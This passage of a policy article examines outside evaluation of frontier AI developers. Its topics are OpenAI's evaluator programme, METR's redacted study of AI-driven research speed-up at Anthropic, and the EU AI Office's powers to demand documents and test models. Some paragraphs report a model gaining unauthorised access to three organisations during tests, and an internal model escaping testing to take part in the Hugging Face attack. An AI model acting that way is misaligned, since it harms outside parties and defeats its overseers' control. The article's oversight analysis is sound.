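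Employees had recent reasons to worry about this. On 9 October, five weeks before the programme began, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

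Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator may still send something the rules forbid. Either way, a cautious colleague would now say less to an evaluator, or ask a manager first. OpenAI's approved lists could reduce this uncertainty for the people on them, if approval also protects them when they say something embarrassing, but the lists make an unapproved conversation look more like misconduct for everyone else.

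### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx compared this to being an employee who could talk about the company only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

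Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners, but noted that the announcement cites the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

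OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for particular safety claims. This is a fair defence of a first trial, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a monitor works may learn more from reading its records and trying to attack it than from months of office messages. Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027.

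However, the defence does not show that OpenAI has kept the pledge. If the company chooses both the claims and the material for testing them, evaluators are less likely to discover a problem nobody thought to ask about. General access to internal messages would help, though it would somewhat reduce employees' privacy. OpenAI could reasonably have said that employee-like access would take a year to prepare, but lists of the people evaluators may talk to are harder to reconcile with Altman's promise.

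Gyges had criticised Anthropic's plan on different grounds in September, before it began. He argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw from the audit. The comparison with banking also fails on an important point, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

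METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to AI companies. METR had told readers that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate before it questioned a more important claim in November. The record does not address the point about authority.

### The November report on Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models do much of its research could soon build far more capable ones, leaving people less time to notice problems. METR's staff spent a combined total of nearly 140 working days on the study over eleven weeks, compared with the 18 that the August investigators spent at OpenAI. Besides the interviews, METR examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use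 of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. By these estimates, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's contribution.

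Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

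The benchmark calculation is the easiest for a reader to follow. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. For example, if it recorded a rise of 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 after, the ratio would be 1.9, but if the earlier rise was really 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

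Someone who finds 1.4 more plausible than 1.9 cannot see the other evidence that led METR to settle on about two. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is even harder to check, because it depends on how researchers spend their time and what slows them down. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing this kind of evidence would matter most, since another expert might interpret it differently. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

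METR corrected Anthropic despite the redactions. The company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but only readers of the private report could see how much doubt it left out. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

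Another incident shows that a ban on vetoes does not stop a company from cancelling a check before it produces findings. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was free to publish its findings but had none here, so it could only disclose the cancellation. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

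Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That risk is a strong reason not to publish the information, particularly in a report about AI progress that may already be too fast, but a weaker reason to refuse access to a second evaluator that accepts the same duty of secrecy. The second evaluator could make its own estimate from the same evidence, and the two organisations could then publish how much their estimates differed without revealing the evidence.

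Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing material. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In her letter she did not offer a supervised reading or any other arrangement like the protective orders that American courts use for source code. A parliamentary committee can ask for documents, but it has little practical means of compelling a company based in California to produce them.

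## What a regulator can demand: the European AI Office

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company in California to hand over documents and open its models to testing, and fine it for refusing. Byrne's committee could only ask Anthropic for the missing parts of METR's report. The Commission's powers cover developers ("providers" in the Act) that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control.

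The Commission's AI Office has supervised these developers since August 2025 but could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change that date. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's consolidated text of late July shows no changes to the three articles that the Office would use in an investigation.

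### Asking for documents

An investigation would normally start with a request under Article 91 of the AI Act. The European Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The AI Office could ask for the test prompts, the chatbot's answers and the rules for deciding which answers counted as blocked. If the developer had counted vague but partly useful answers as blocked, the AI Office could dispute the figure from these documents alone. METR found a similar fault in Anthropic's staff survey without running any test.

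### Testing the model

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint outside experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

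The Act gives few details about this access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission may demand:

- the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have;
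- a minimum speed for the model's responses;
- that the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests.

As written, this is broader than any of the three access levels Charnock and colleagues proposed. The rule on speed would have helped the investigators at OpenAI in August. Switching off the logs keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could argue that a test of its chatbot's answers does not require the weights.

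The Commission would need little computing power to test the 99% claim. By the same formula as before, it takes about 800 requests to tell a true failure rate of 2% from a claimed 1%, which would cost $16 at the illustrative 2 cents each. But someone who knows biology has to read the answers, and at 15 minutes each that would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one specialist's time.

The Commission may have difficulty finding independent specialists, because the evaluators with the most experience of leading models are also the most likely to have contracts with AI developers. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any such contracts over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all worked under agreements with OpenAI this year. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but a developer can object to an appointment.

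### Measures and fines

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

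In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Without this power, a developer could keep selling a dangerous model while it disputed the evidence.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts these refusals under the same 3% limit as other breaches. A lower limit could make it cheaper to hide evidence of a fault than to admit the fault. The Act does not require the Commission to presume that a model is unsafe when its developer withholds evidence, although the Product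 Liability Directive has a similar presumption for defective products.

### The developer's right to answer

Since the Commission can fine a developer and ban its product, fair procedure also has to protect the developer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The developer receives every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they agree not to share it with their client. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel.

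These terms are similar to the protective orders in American source-code disputes, and much better than those Cybergenetics first offered in *Pickett*. The regulation gives outside challengers fewer rights. Anyone, including a researcher who finds a fault, can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, but only a company that builds on the model has a right to comment before the Commission closes a case that its complaint started.

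### What the code of practice says about outside evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks. A company may skip the independent evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed. It may also skip it if it searched for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

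A company could use the second exception quite often because so few organisations can test these models, and one that offered poor terms might get no qualified applicants. The code also lets companies decide what access is appropriate for each test. Its examples include access to the chain of thought and to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

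Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them for tests that follow certain rules. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only the evaluators a company selects.

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign, and Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, so it may eventually set terms for work like METR's at Anthropic.

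### Staff and money

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also consult its 60-member scientific panel, although the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists most members as academics, who have other jobs.

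The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has no legal power to demand access and tests models by agreement with their developers. But by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. That year, the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating AI risks, roughly an eighth of the institute's annual funding.

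The AI Office may be stronger than these figures make it look. Tests can run on a developer's own machines, at a speed the Commission sets, though the regulation doesn't specify who pays. The unit's 36 people have roughly 7,900 working days a year between them, and METR's study of Anthropic took about 140. The unit could therefore do several studies of that size while also reviewing documents and following up incidents. Skill is probably scarcer than time, because AI companies and evaluators such as METR recruit the same specialists.

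The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An OpenAI engineer who isn't on Apollo's approved list could use it to report that a test had been dropped, and the Commission could then request the records without having to ask OpenAI to confirm the report.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked what access these developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.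 More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission can therefore learn about terms that companies and evaluators usually keep private, but it has no duty to publish the answers.

In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI had received a request about the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic had received one about a model that gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests that summer. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

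Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

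Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, but it would leave a large gap. OpenAI never sold the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have no right to test it. The Commission could still examine GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that was also involved, and ask how OpenAI protects its released models, since the same staff and systems may also protect the internal ones.

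A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine. Its record with social media suggests that fines may take years. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later.

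### Testing by agreement in the United States

No American federal agency has powers like those in Article 92. Federal testing has relied on agreements such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government can still compel companies to produce documents by other means. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny.

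State laws mainly require developers to publish information. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though they don't have to use any. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state would need evidence that a statement was false. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires safety plans and incident reports. A broader California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

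Two proposals from autumn 2026 would go further. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

Dario Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place evaluators inside the leading companies whether or not those companies invited them. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

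David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. The objection has some force, because a company that already hosts evaluators would find compulsory testing easier than a new competitor would. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a small company. Most small companies would avoid that cost if the law covered only the most capable models. This limit would do less to stop the leading developers from influencing what the tests measure, because regulators with few specialists would have to rely on those companies for technical advice.
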